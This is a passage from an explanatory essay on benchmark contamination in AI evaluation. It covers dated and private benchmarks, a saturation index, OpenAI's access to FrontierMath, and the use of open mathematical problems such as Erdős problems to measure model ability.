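LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. It collects coding contest problems and their dates, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after the model's training data ends. LiveAoPSBench takes problems from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics forum, and also lets the tester choose the period they come from. *MathArena* describes LiveAoPSBench as a simulation of live testing after the fact, and notes that it contains no problems from 2025.

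Another test compares a model's scores on contest problems from different dates. If the scores drop sharply at the model's training cut-off, exposure to the older problems is a likely reason, unless the contests got harder at about the same time. A slow decline that begins before the cut-off suggests instead that the problems got harder.

A dated test needs new problems regularly, because each problem is safe only for models whose training data predates it. AIME 2025 was new to the models of early 2025, but a developer training a model now could include it in the training data. Dates also don't stop developers from tuning models to the test. Nvidia's Nemotron configuration, for example, listed a version of LiveCodeBench as validation data.

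### Private questions

Secrecy might seem a simpler solution, since a hidden question need not be replaced every year. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether hidden tests stay useful for longer. They annotated 60 text benchmarks, recording properties such as age, size and whether the questions were public, and measured how saturated each one was. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have reached its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference, the index of saturation is

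$$\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right].$$

The saturation measure is close to 1 when the gap between the top models' scores is small compared with chance variation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues warn benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated one time in 16, so even finding all four private benchmarks unsaturated would not have been convincing evidence that secrecy helps. The lack of a difference is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't.

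The count of 29 also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 92 per cent on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90, their method gives an index of 0.93, while the ordinary standard error would give 0.09. The order of the benchmarks changes much less than the index values do, so the comparison between public and private benchmarks depends less on this choice than the count does.

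Saturation doesn't measure contamination, because models can reach the top of a test by becoming good at the task, which secrecy was never meant to prevent. But training on questions from the same distribution would also produce saturation. Once developers know a hidden test's format and topics, they can train models on similar questions, as they could for ARC-AGI's private sets.

#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

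A model developer can have access to a private test. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and owns them. It has the solutions to 250 of them and receives only the statements of the other 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about these arrangements.

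In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the FrontierMath material for training. If OpenAI has kept to the agreement, its models have had no direct exposure to the material. Epoch AI doesn't mention any limit on other uses, such as choosing between two versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores.

If an OpenAI model did much worse on the 50 problems whose solutions were withheld than on the other 250, and rival models did not, OpenAI's access would be a likely explanation. Comparing with rivals would correct for any difference in difficulty between the two sets, as ConStat's reference models do. The check is not very sensitive, because for a model that solves about 60 per cent of the problems, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

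Withholding solutions also gives less protection than withholding whole problems. Wang and Heckel's test-time alignment improved models by training them on test questions without the correct answers, and a developer could do the same with the 50 statements.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to FrontierMath that corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems because of errors, leaving 338. Twelve of these are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the rest. The errors may have taken longer to find because the problems were secret and few people could check them. MathArena's researchers had objected to private benchmarks partly because outsiders can't verify the results.

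### Open problems

Nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved problem. djbinder reports that in a few months of 2026, AIs and people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

These results are better evidence than any benchmark score that models can go beyond the solutions in their training data, but they don't rule out every kind of exposure. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, describes a range of cases. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from an overlooked paper. Towards the other end, it combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do. Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. He and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known methods.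 Others, including the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of many papers.

#### Successes without a denominator

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often the model failed. If two companies each announce 50 solutions, but one tried 100 problems and the other tried 5,000, their success rates are 50 per cent and 1 per cent.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is unusual because the number of attempts is known. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it covered 372, or about 9 per cent, of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given its model. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of all the problems it was given. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 per cent. Nobody can tell from the two rates whether the company's models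 had improved without knowing how it chose the problems and how much computing it used each time.

A person may also have supplied some of the insight. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. They also found that only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than general proofs.

The dozens of solutions that djbinder mentions likewise include some that AI found and some that people found with its help. Their total measures the progress of mathematics with AI, but can't give any one model's success rate.

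#### A fixed set of open problems

FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to measure that rate. Bloom chose interesting and difficult problems that were open in August 2026, and he and Adamczewski turned them into 68 tasks. In each task, the model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Each attempt is limited to 72 hours and $300, with no human help or internet access.

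In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. This is consistent with the many solutions announced elsewhere, because Bloom had picked the hardest and most interesting problems still left, and the budget was small. The scores are too low to rank the models, since a difference of two problems could easily be luck. They may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but spend its whole budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean, especially if the argument depends on standard theorems that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

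Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of open problems. Epoch AI retires each problem once a model solves it, because later solutions would not be new discoveries, and for the same reason it reports no percentage scores for the collection. Two models released a year apart may therefore never face the same open problems under the same conditions, which makes open problems a poor basis for the comparison claim.
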